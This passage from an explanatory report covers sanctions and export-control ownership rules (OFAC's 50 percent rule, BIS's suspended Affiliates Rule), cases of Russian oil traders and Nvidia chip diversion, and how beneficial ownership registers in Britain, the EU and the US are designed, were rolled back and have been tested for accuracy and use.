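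OFAC can also act against a sale that exists only on paper, because property remains blocked if a blocked person still has an interest in it, whatever the share register shows. Under the 2026 guidance, warning signs include a transfer to a relative, a price that unrelated parties would not have agreed to, and a sale close to the date of the sanctions. Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire under American sanctions, had transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he kept an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks.

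Two investment firms that had relied on the 50 percent line also faced OFAC enforcement in 2025. GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, managed an investment for Suleiman Kerimov, another sanctioned Russian, through his nephew. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC imposed a penalty of about $216 million. Jenner & Block report that IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, settled for about $11.5 million after receiving similar advice. In both cases senior managers had dealt with Kerimov or his representatives and knew he was involved. A bank employee who sees only a share register would have much less reason to suspect his involvement.

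### The Affiliates Rule

The US Commerce Department keeps a separate list for exports, called the Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds foreign organisations that it has reason to believe threaten American security or foreign policy, and exporters then need a licence to send them many American goods. For years the restrictions covered a listed company's branches, which are legally part of the company, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary abroad and buy through it until BIS listed the subsidiary too.

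BIS acknowledged this weakness in its Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025). It had often needed to issue further rules to list more affiliates, and listed firms could respond by creating new ones. The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and copied the Treasury's test, so any foreign company at least half owned by one or more listed entities automatically came under the same restrictions.

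The rule also meant that exporters could no longer rely on the published list alone, because many restricted companies would not be on it. They had to find out who owned their customers, and they were strictly liable for mistakes. If an exporter knew that a listed entity owned part of a customer but could not establish how much, the exporter had to resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption. If a listed entity held a significant minority stake in a customer or shared directors with it, the exporter needed to make further checks, but the restrictions did not apply automatically.

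The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, during a trade truce between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports a similar concession by China, which suspended its own measures for another two months. In the meantime, the older standard applies again, so the Entity List does not cover a listed firm's foreign subsidiary unless BIS has listed it separately.

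### Russian oil traders with one email server

In October 2025 new sanctions hit Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil producers. Much of their oil was soon travelling under other companies' names. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* connected 48 trading companies that had different addresses and appeared to be independent, but all used the same private email server. According to The Moscow Times (2026), the journalists found more than 440 web domains that relied on the server. They then searched customs records from Russia and India for oil exporters whose names resembled those domains. One match, Foxton FZCO in Dubai, had exported $5.6 billion of oil.

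A network of oil traders handled more than 80 percent of the crude that Rosneft produced for export, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia's Shadowy Oil Export Network Shows Signs of Central Coordination* (2026). Its largest exporter, Redwood Global Supply, grew as direct exports by Rosneft and Lukoil fell. The traders sold the oil to one another and replaced specific descriptions of its source with generic ones. They also exploited the delay between a company's registration and its appearance in a public register. By the time an investigator identified a trader, it might already be using another name. Tankers once associated with Rosneft had passed to anonymous owners.

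The shared server is good evidence that the same person or group administered the companies. It does not show who owned them, and the *Financial Times* found no conclusive proof of who controlled the network. A bank that doesn't know who the owners are cannot apply the 50 Percent Rule, because it has no ownership percentages to add up.

Britain responded by sanctioning the companies themselves. The *Financial Times* had tentatively identified the network with Coral Energy, a trader based in the United Arab Emirates that later became 2Rivers. Britain had earlier sanctioned two 2Rivers companies and 20 tankers (Lloyd's List, *UK expands sanctions on Russia's 'shadow fleet' and targets trader*). On 24 February 2026 it added 175 companies in the network to its sanctions list at once (Wickham, 2026, *UK Targets Russian Oil Fleet With Biggest Sanctions Hit in Years*). Sanctioning a whole network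 removes the existing substitutes, but its owners can still form new companies.

Russian oil exports had already fallen from 3.8 million barrels a day in December to 2.8 million in February. The Maritime Executive attributes the drop to sanctions, American pressure on buyers, Ukrainian attacks and the interception of tankers. This makes it weak evidence of what adding companies to sanctions lists achieves.

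### Nvidia chips and Megaspeed

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, compared Chinese government records with trade and company data to find out how the chips still got there. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips through little-known suppliers with no evident credentials.

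The largest case it discusses, and the least certain, is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed began as a subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. According to Thairath Online, 7Road sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company that belonged to Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singapore shell company, whose owner is now Megaspeed's chief executive. After the two sales, 7Road no longer appeared in the chain of ownership.

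Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed that about 136,000 chips had arrived. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials noticed this number did not match the size of the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed, and began examining whether some of the hardware had gone to China. Singapore opened its own investigation. C4ADS concludes only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, and neither the ownership chain nor the mismatch proves that Megaspeed broke the law. Even if the Affiliates Rule were in force, it would restrict Megaspeed only if listed entities owned at least half of the company.

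Penalties are easier to collect from established firms than from shells. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making machines, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary (Fortune, 2026). A shell company can deliver its goods and close before anyone fines it, and it may have no assets to pay with.

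A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 relies less on tracing the buyer's owners. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for certain buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A new Singapore company outside that exception needs a licence even if it isn't on any list. The rule also restricts chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so exporters still have to trace the ultimate owners of those data centres' customers.

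## What do beneficial ownership rules require?

Beneficial ownership rules require a company to trace its own ultimate owners. Without them, an exporter who has to trace a customer's owners may find only an agent's name in the public record. Most national rules follow one international standard, but Britain, the European Union and the United States have applied it very differently, and the United States has now exempted almost every company its law covered.

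### The Financial Action Task Force

The Group of Seven governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has about forty members, and regional bodies extend its standards to more than 200 countries and territories. *The FATF Recommendations* (2012), which FATF last amended in June 2026, set out what each country should do against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Recommendation 24 covers companies and other legal persons, and Recommendation 25 covers trusts and similar arrangements.

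FATF relies on peer reviews, called mutual evaluations, since it cannot fine a country or strike down its laws. Experts from other countries read the country's laws and interview officials and banks. They grade how closely the law matches each recommendation, from "compliant" down to "non-compliant", and separately grade how well the system works in practice. A country can pass a good law on company ownership and still get a low mark for how it works in practice because nobody checks what companies file.

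Countries with serious weaknesses may be placed on one of two public lists. Those on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their problems under increased monitoring. For those on the "black list", which has included North Korea and Iran for years, FATF calls on other countries to protect themselves. Foreign banks check customers from listed countries more closely, which can make ordinary payments slower and more expensive, so governments usually want to get off the list quickly. Lenders also apply pressure. Loans from the International Monetary Fund routinely come with commitments on ownership transparency in public contracts, according to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons*, a non-binding guide from March 2023.

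### What companies and governments must record

FATF toughened Recommendation 24 in March 2022 because its peer reviews had found that countries were generally not doing enough to stop the misuse of companies. The earlier version let countries rely on a single source of ownership information. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) describes the replacement as a "multi-pronged approach". Companies must hold information about their own beneficial owners. A public authority must also hold it in a register, unless the country has another mechanism that gives officials equally efficient access. Countries must add further sources, such as banks' customer files, where the risks make them necessary.

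Beneficial ownership information must be adequate, accurate and up to date. It is adequate if it identifies the human beings concerned and explains how they own or control the company. It is accurate if somebody has verified it against reliable, independent documents or data. It is up to date if the company corrects it within a reasonable time of a change, and FATF gives one month as an example. FATF wants countries to check both who the named person is and whether that person really is the beneficial owner, and a passport can establish only the first. Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* welcomed the new duty to verify but noted that FATF gave little detail on what would be enough.

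Some facts about a company should be open to everyone, including its name, legal form, registered office and directors. Delaware's public record of an LLC falls short because it does not list the LLC's managers. FATF does not require countries to publish the names of beneficial owners.

The revised standard also covers nominees and bearer shares, both of which can keep an owner's name off the record. Nominees must disclose that they are nominees and identify the person who appointed them, whom FATF calls the nominator. A country can instead license professional nominees and make them keep the nominator's details, or ban nominees altogether. Bearer shares belong to whoever physically holds the certificate, so an owner can sell a company by handing over the certificates. Countries must ban new bearer shares and require existing ones to be converted into registered shares or held by a regulated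 institution that knows who owns them.

Countries also have to consider foreign companies with sufficient links to their territory, such as valuable property or employees there. Otherwise an owner could avoid a strict register at home by using a company registered in a country with looser rules.

### Trusts and foundations

In a trust, one person, the settlor, hands property to a trustee, who must manage it for the beneficiaries. In most legal systems that have trusts, a trust is not a legal person and has no shares. The trustee legally owns the property but is not allowed to use it for herself, and the beneficiaries may have no say in how she manages it. A test based on percentages would therefore be hard to apply, particularly if the trustee can decide each year which beneficiary gets what.

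Recommendation 25, which FATF revised in February 2023, therefore requires information on everyone with a defined role: the settlor, the trustees, the beneficiaries or the class of people who may benefit, any protector (someone with power to supervise or replace the trustees), and anyone else who has ultimate control. The trustee must collect and hold this information. Countries must make sure officials can get it quickly, but they do not have to set up a register of trusts. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership and Transparency of Legal Arrangements* (2024) explains the new duties.

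Foundations, such as those Vladimir Potanin used in Liechtenstein, are legal persons, so Recommendation 24 applies to them, but they have no owners. FATF suggests treating them much like trusts, by looking at their founders, their beneficiaries and the people who manage them.

### The ownership and control tests

FATF's definition of a company's beneficial owner covers anyone who ultimately has a controlling ownership interest and anyone who exercises ultimate control by other means. Countries usually define the ownership part as a percentage. FATF allows any threshold up to 25 percent and suggests a lower one where the risk is higher. The control part has no percentage, and it applies even to people with a stake below the threshold or no stake.

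Suppose Ruth Kessler's bakery has taken on investors. Kessler Holdings now owns 60 percent of it, and Ruth shares Kessler Holdings with her brother Paul, 70 percent to 30. Marta Lind appears on the bakery's books as the owner of another 30 percent, but under a private contract she votes as Victor Hale tells her and passes the profits to him. Grace Obi owns the last 10 percent, and the operating agreement lets her appoint three of the bakery's five managers. With a threshold of 25 percent, the tests give these results:

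| Person | Stake in the bakery | Beneficial owner? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 42% (0.7 × 0.6) | Yes | Ownership |
| Paul | 18% (0.3 × 0.6) | No | Below the threshold, with no other control |
| Marta | 30% on paper | No | Nominee for Victor |
| Victor | 30% through Marta | Yes | Ownership |
| Grace | 10% | Yes | Appoints most of the managers |

The bakery has three beneficial owners, and a bank that looked only at the list of members would find only one of them, Grace, who has the smallest stake. If the country lowered its threshold to 15 percent, Paul would become the fourth. If Grace could appoint only one manager, she would no longer be a beneficial owner, because FATF does not regard a minority investor's right to a single representative as control. An ordinary bank loan to the bakery would rarely count as control either, but a loan that converts into voting shares might.

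Multiplying stakes along a chain can understate a person's power. If Ruth owned 55 percent of Kessler Holdings, and it owned 40 percent of the bakery, her share would come to 22 percent. But her majority would let her decide how Kessler Holdings votes, so in practice she would control the whole 40 percent. British law would treat all 40 percent as hers because she has a majority stake in Kessler Holdings. The EU's new regulation starts by multiplying, but it has a separate rule for chains that combine ownership with control, and it would also count Ruth as a beneficial owner.

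Some owners split a stake among relatives. FATF lets countries combine the interests of shareholders who act jointly, and British law treats each shareholder in a joint arrangement as holding the combined total. But FATF accepts that control through family or friends is hard to detect and will matter less in the routine work of a register.

Sometimes nobody meets either test. If the threshold is 20 percent, for example, six equal shareholders would all fall below it. In that case, banks and registers that follow FATF's standard record a senior manager, without treating that person as a beneficial owner. This distinction could matter for a company run by an AI.

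### Britain's public register

Since 2016, British companies have had to identify their "people with significant control" to Companies House, the national company registry, which anyone can search for free. A person belongs on the register if they hold more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or otherwise have significant influence or control. The public can see the person's name, nationality, month and year of birth, correspondence address and type of control. Home addresses and exact birth dates normally stay private.

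The register often lists another company instead of a human owner. If both of Ruth's companies were British, the bakery's entry would list Kessler Holdings, because Kessler Holdings has to file its own entry. A reader could then look up Kessler Holdings and find Ruth with 70 percent and Paul with 30. This works as long as every company in the chain is British or subject to similar disclosure. Parliament created a separate register in 2022 for foreign companies that own land in Britain.

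For years Companies House accepted almost anything a company filed. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave it the power to question and reject information, and compulsory identity checks began on 18 November 2025. New directors and new people with significant control must now prove who they are, either through a government service that compares their face with an identity document or through an authorised agent such as an accountant. People already in these roles had a twelve-month transition period.

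Each verified person gets a personal code and uses it for every company in which they have a role. Companies House can therefore link one person's fifty companies even if the spelling of their name varies between filings. But an identity check cannot show that the person is telling the truth about owning the company, so Marta could verify her identity and still hide Victor.

### The European Union and "legitimate interest"

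The European Union (EU) required its members to set up central registers of beneficial owners in 2015, and in 2018 it required them to let any member of the public see the main details. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the rule on public access on 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*, which decided two challenges from Luxembourg. In one, a businessman argued that publication put him at risk of kidnapping and violence because he often travelled to unstable countries.

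The judges accepted that fighting money laundering could justify some intrusion into private life, but thought that open access went further than necessary. Anyone could use the data to profile a person's wealth and investments, and the owner could do little about misuse once people had copied and shared it. The European Commission had defended open access partly because "legitimate interest", the test in the 2015 rules, was hard to define. The judges said this difficulty did not justify giving everyone access. They added that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days of the ruling.

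The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering package is meant to make the narrower test workable. A new directive lists groups that qualify, including journalists, academics and campaigners who work on financial crime, and people considering a transaction with the company. Registers normally have 12 working days to decide on a request, and member states must recognise each other's approvals. Police, tax authorities and other competent authorities have direct access. Member states had until July 2026 to adopt these access rules.

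A regulation in the same package will apply directly in every member state from 10 July 2027. It defines an ownership interest as 25 percent or more, and the Commission can lower the figure to 15 percent for higher-risk types of company. The change from open to restricted access makes little difference to a bank or the police, but ordinary creditors, and reporters who want to compare thousands of owners with a leaked customer list, now depend on how generously each registrar interprets the law.

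### The American database as Congress designed it

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) on 1 January 2021, overriding President Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, was to collect reports for use against money laundering, terrorism and tax fraud, and keep them in a database closed to the public. Federal agencies could search it, state and local police needed a court's permission, and banks needed their customer's consent.

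The CTA covered corporations, LLCs and similar entities created by filing a document with a state office, and foreign companies registered to do business in a state. A beneficial owner was anyone who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. FinCEN deliberately kept the definition of "substantial control" broad. According to Open Ownership, it wanted to cover unusual forms of control, including those in decentralised autonomous organisations, which are groups that coordinate their decisions through software on a blockchain.

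Each report gave the owner's name, date of birth, address and passport or driving licence number, with an image of the document. Companies formed from 2024 also had to name the "company applicant", meaning the person who filed the formation papers and whoever directed the filing. FinCEN's rule took effect on 1 January 2024. Companies formed before then had a year to report, those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30 days. A person who wilfully failed to report, or reported false information, faced a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, adjusted for inflation, and a criminal penalty of up to $10,000 and two years in prison.

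The CTA exempted 23 categories of company. Many, such as banks, already disclosed their owners to another regulator. The most debatable exemption was for large operating companies, defined as those with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, an American office and more than $5 million in annual revenue. Congress assumed that such companies were unlikely to be used for money laundering. Open Ownership points out that similar exemptions elsewhere have shifted abuse towards the exempt companies. The exemption also left the reporting duty mainly on small firms, so Ruth's bakery and its empty parent would both have had to report, while a supermarket chain would not.

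| | Britain | EU, 2024 package | US, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership threshold | More than 25% | 25% or more | 25% or more |
| Time to report a change | 14 days | 28 days | 30 days |
| Who can search | Anyone | Authorities, businesses that must check customers, people with a legitimate interest | Authorities, and banks with the customer's consent |
| Check on what the company files | Owners prove their identity | Registers must verify the information | Company supplies an image of an identity document |

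### From 32 million companies to 20,000

The original rule covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Opponents challenged the CTA in courts around the country, and federal judges in Texas blocked it nationwide in two cases, *Texas Top Cop Shop* and *Smith*, around the time of the first deadline. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the Supreme Court lifted the *Texas Top Cop Shop* block on 23 January 2025, but the *Smith* order kept the reporting duty suspended until the judge lifted that order on 18 February.

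The revived duty lasted less than two weeks. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the CTA against American citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule later that month removed domestic companies from the definition of a reporting company. FinCEN made the change permanent in a final rule issued on 11 August 2026, which took effect three days later.

Only companies formed under foreign law and registered to do business in the United States still have to report. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that there are about 20,000 of them, or one in every 1,600 of the companies originally covered. Their reports leave out any beneficial owner who is a "US person". Morrison Foerster note that a foreign company with only American owners must still file, but its report names none of them.

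The exemption for domestic companies depends on where the company was formed, not on its owners' nationality. A foreign official who forms a Delaware LLC has nothing to report, but he would have to report if he formed a company in Panama and registered it to do business in Delaware. Anyone can therefore avoid the remaining duty by forming a Delaware LLC instead.

FinCEN also plans to delete what exempt companies and people have already reported. McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026) explains that officials will identify Americans by the documents they filed, such as a US passport or a state driving licence. FinCEN intends to carry out this deletion once, and does not expect to delete Americans' data from reports that arrive after 10 February 2027.

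The CTA remains law. In December 2025 the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that Congress had the power to pass it and that, on its face, it did not violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. A small-business group asked the Supreme Court to strike the law down so that no future administration could apply it to domestic companies again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. On 5 October 2026 the court declined to hear that challenge and a related one, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026). A later Treasury could therefore restore domestic reporting by issuing a new rule, although it would have to collect the deleted data again.

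### The arguments for and against the exemption

The Treasury's main reason is the burden on small businesses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the rule would relieve millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites FinCEN's own estimate that compliance would take more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion in the first two years. Spread over 32.6 million businesses, that is roughly $900 and less than five hours each. CPA Practice Advisor's *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* reports that the National Federation of Independent Business, which campaigned against the CTA, claims a much larger saving of more than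 $128 billion.

Opponents had other objections. A baker who had never heard of FinCEN might worry about penalties of $500 a day, even though the law punished only wilful violations. A database of identity details for tens of millions of people is an attractive target for hackers. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general argued that regulating companies is a job for the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026).

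The Treasury Secretary can exempt a class of companies only after finding that collecting their information would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful against crime. Leddy (2026), in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, quotes the Treasury's view that the CTA calls for a "balancing test" between the usefulness of the information and the cost of supplying it. She also quotes Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S., an anti-corruption group, who argued that the rule would frustrate investigations of drug cartels while the administration claimed to be putting maximum pressure on them.

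Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) sets out their claims that FinCEN exempted 99.9 percent of businesses against the wishes of Congress, skipped required steps and failed to consult properly with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. Delaware and Nevada, both popular places to form companies, are among the plaintiffs. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), the states filed in federal court in Oregon and asked the judge to stop FinCEN from deleting records while the case continues, arguing that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules. It was unclear whether FinCEN had already started deleting them.

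The cost argument is strongest for a business like Ruth's, with an obvious owner and little money to hide, and weaker for a Delaware LLC with no staff and a foreign owner, which the final rule also exempts. The claim that information on domestic companies would not be highly useful fits poorly with the many American companies in the World Bank and UN study of grand corruption. However, given that study's age and American slant, it is not enough to establish how useful the database would have been.

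FATF is reviewing the United States and will issue its own assessment. It rated the country non-compliant with Recommendation 24 in 2016 and raised the rating to largely compliant in 2024, after the CTA took effect. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, told Leddy that the retreat risks censure.

### What American banks and states still ask

FinCEN's separate Customer Due Diligence Rule still requires banks to identify the beneficial owners of most companies that open accounts. A bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. Since an order of February 2026, a bank may limit this check to a company's first account, cases where new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers, and cases where its own risk procedures require a check. FinCEN must also revise the rule to fit the narrower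 CTA, so the duty may shrink further. Each bank keeps the information in its own files, so an investigator has to know which bank to ask.

New York tried to keep its own register through the LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature had taken the act's definitions from the CTA, so when FinCEN removed domestic companies from the federal definition, they were removed from the New York law too. It now applies only to LLCs formed outside the United States that register to do business in the state. The legislature passed a bill to cover American LLCs again, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025.

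## Do beneficial ownership registers work?

An ownership register can hold accurate information that investigators never use, and investigators can use it without reducing crime. Supporters of registers often treat accuracy, use and effect on crime as a single claim. A register might correctly name the minister who owns a London flat, although no prosecutor ever looks him up. If a prosecutor does, the next corrupt minister may buy in Dubai instead. Researchers know most about accuracy, and much of what they have found is unfavourable. The evidence on use consists mainly of individual cases, and the best studies of effects measure property purchases, not crime.

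### Emails to company formation agents

Before governments built ownership registers, the formation agent who set up a company was often the only person who could ask who the customer was. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents did ask. Around 2010 and 2011, they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 formation agents and law firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms were American. The consultants asked how much a company would cost and, in almost every version of the email, which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant with FATF's standard if it asked for a certified copy of a passport or similar photo document.

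They randomly varied the emails. Some firms heard from a low-risk customer in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. Others heard from a man in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, or from a Lebanese, Pakistani, Palestinian or Yemeni citizen who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions kept the low-risk customer but mentioned FATF's rules, mentioned possible penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

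In 48 percent of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for none at all. The table covers the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. The last column shows what the researchers called the "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to email before one offered a company without an identity check.

| Version of the email | No reply | Firm asked for certified ID | Firm offered a company without ID | Emails needed per such offer |
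|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 45% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 11.3 |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 18.5 |
| FATF's rules mentioned | 49% | 16.9% | 9.0% | 11.2 |
| Rules and penalties mentioned | 50% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 13.2 |
| Extra payment offered | 50% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 16.6 |

The man from Uzbekistan got fewer replies, but signs of corruption made almost no difference to whether the firms that replied asked for certified documents. About a third did in either case. Firms were warier of the possible terrorist, but 23 of the 425 emails from that customer still led to an offer with no identity check. Reminding firms of FATF's rules did not help. In a separate American sample, mentioning the tax authority reduced offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent.

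Half of the firms never replied. If they were politely refusing, the results would be less alarming. To find out, the researchers sent these firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of them had probably not been screening out risky customers.

The researchers were surprised to find that anonymous companies were easier to get in rich countries than in tax havens. A customer would need to email about 25 firms in tax havens to get one, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered one. In the American sample, 41.5 percent of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the worst states. The United States did not license formation agents or make them collect identity documents, so an American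 firm could fall short of the international standard without breaking American law. Tax havens had tightened their rules under pressure from larger countries.

Even the havens' better average offers limited protection against a customer who keeps trying. Let q be the chance that any one firm offers an anonymous company. If q is the same for every firm, the chance of getting at least one offer from n emails is

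1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In rich countries, each email had about a 13 percent chance of success, so a customer who sent ten would succeed at least once about three times out of four. In tax havens the chance was about 4 percent, and a customer who sent fifty would succeed at least once 87 percent of the time. A customer who insisted on a Jersey company would probably fail, but few people who want to hide money care where their company is registered.

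### The same test ten years later, and with banks

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of about 5,400 emails, sent in 2020 and 2021. Britain and the EU had set up ownership registers since the first round. Offers without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the small rise may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign of improvement. The experiment could not have detected a benefit from the registers, because it recorded only what formation agents asked for.

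The same team compared the first round's results with a database of each country's laws on financial secrecy and money laundering. Firms in countries with stricter laws checked more, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in compliance. The United States was the most important outlier, with much weaker practice than its laws suggest.

Banks did no better at telling risky customers from harmless ones. Findley and colleagues formed a dozen real companies, some of which looked like risks for corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks asking for accounts. According to *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), the banks treated risky and harmless companies nearly alike, both in whether they offered an account and in whether they properly identified the owners. The amount of money on offer also made little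 difference. The researchers therefore suspect that staff were following a routine rather than pursuing profit or weighing risk.

### Errors in the British registers

The British register is public, so outsiders can audit it. *The End of Londongrad?* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) reports that before the recent identity checks, fraudsters had registered companies under names such as Jesus Christ and Donald Duck. Such names are embarrassing but easy to find, and a nominee's plausible name does more harm because nothing in the entry looks wrong.

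The most thorough audits cover Britain's Register of Overseas Entities, in which foreign companies that own British land must name their beneficial owners. Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) compared the register with land records for nearly 100,000 properties in England and Wales and found that the true owner was hidden in 44 percent of cases.

| What the register shows | Share of cases |
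|---|---|
| A human owner who appears to be the real one | 56% |
| Only a trustee | 21% |
| A statement that there is no beneficial owner | 10% |
| Nothing, because the company never registered | 8% |
| Another foreign company | 5% |

Some of these entries are lawful, since a company with many small shareholders may have no beneficial owner. But the share of property owners claiming to have none rose from 9 percent for purchases before 2023 to 19 percent for those in 2025, and it is hard to see why companies would have become so much more widely held. Tax Policy Associates suspect that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements. Getting companies to register seems to be easier than getting them to tell the truth. Failure to register at all fell from 9 to 1 percent over the same period, probably because the lawyers who handle purchases remind their clients.

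Collin and colleagues instead traced chains of ownership in the same register, looking up each company listed as an owner until they reached a human being or could trace no further. Among companies from tax havens that had filed, 73 percent appeared to lead to a human owner (or to a British company, which has its own entry elsewhere). Removing probable nominees lowered this to 42 percent. They treated an owner as a probable nominee if the person gave an address in a tax haven or if the chain included a trust or nominee business. For companies from other countries, the same adjustment lowered the figure only from 66 to 65 percent. The method will wrongly exclude some people, such as a Jersey resident who really owns a London flat, so 42 percent is probably too low.

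### What identity checks have changed

The compulsory checks that began in November 2025 target fake and stolen identities. A year later, about 90 percent of live companies had complied, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) gives the precise figure on 11 November as 88.1 percent, with another 11.4 percent on their way to compliance or enforcement. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first prosecutions in September.

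These figures show that the register now contains fewer invented people, but not how many of the verified people are the real owners. Listing someone other than the real owner was the error that the two audits found most often. Directors must verify their identity before a company is formed, but owners have until 14 days afterwards. This also leaves a small gap in which a shell company can move a lot of money.

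EU registers rely partly on banks and other firms that must check their customers. If a customer's entry in the register differs from what the firm knows, the firm reports the discrepancy. *Firms may see leniency on discrepancy reports* (Boffa, 2026) reports that registrars may be lenient for now about discrepancies in older entries, because the EU's new format rules do not yet apply to those entries. Suppose Marta Lind is on the register as an owner of Ruth Kessler's bakery, and the bakery's bank discovers Lind's private contract with Victor Hale. The bank's report would prompt the registrar to investigate. Discrepancy reports can therefore catch a nominee, which a passport check cannot, but only if the bank discovers the contract. The banks in the email experiment showed little curiosity about risky customers.

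### Who uses the data

Journalists and campaigners have used public registers to find conflicts of interest. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International used Slovakia's register to identify the Czech prime minister as the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). Collin and colleagues count dozens of news stories that drew on the British overseas register, many about the property of sanctioned oligarchs and politicians' associates from former Soviet countries.

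These successes show that a register can be useful, but not how often it is. They are reported mostly by people who support public access, and searches that find only a nominee are rarely written about. A better measure would be the share of investigations in which an ownership record gave police a name they did not already have.

A confidential register may get much less use than a public one. From 2016, FinCEN collected the names of people behind companies that bought expensive American homes without a mortgage. It published none of them and rarely shared them with other law enforcement agencies, according to an official audit that Collin and colleagues cite. FinCEN may also have lacked the staff to check and analyse what it received.

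### Property purchases after disclosure

Collin and colleagues used the overseas register to measure whether disclosure changes what owners do. The British government revived plans for it in February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and opened it that August. From then on, a foreign company that bought land had to name its beneficial owners to obtain legal title.

The researchers compared companies from 53 tax havens with companies from other foreign countries. Both groups had to disclose their owners, but the tax haven companies had more secrecy to lose. If their purchases fell more than those of the other companies after February 2022, the difference is the estimated effect of the register.

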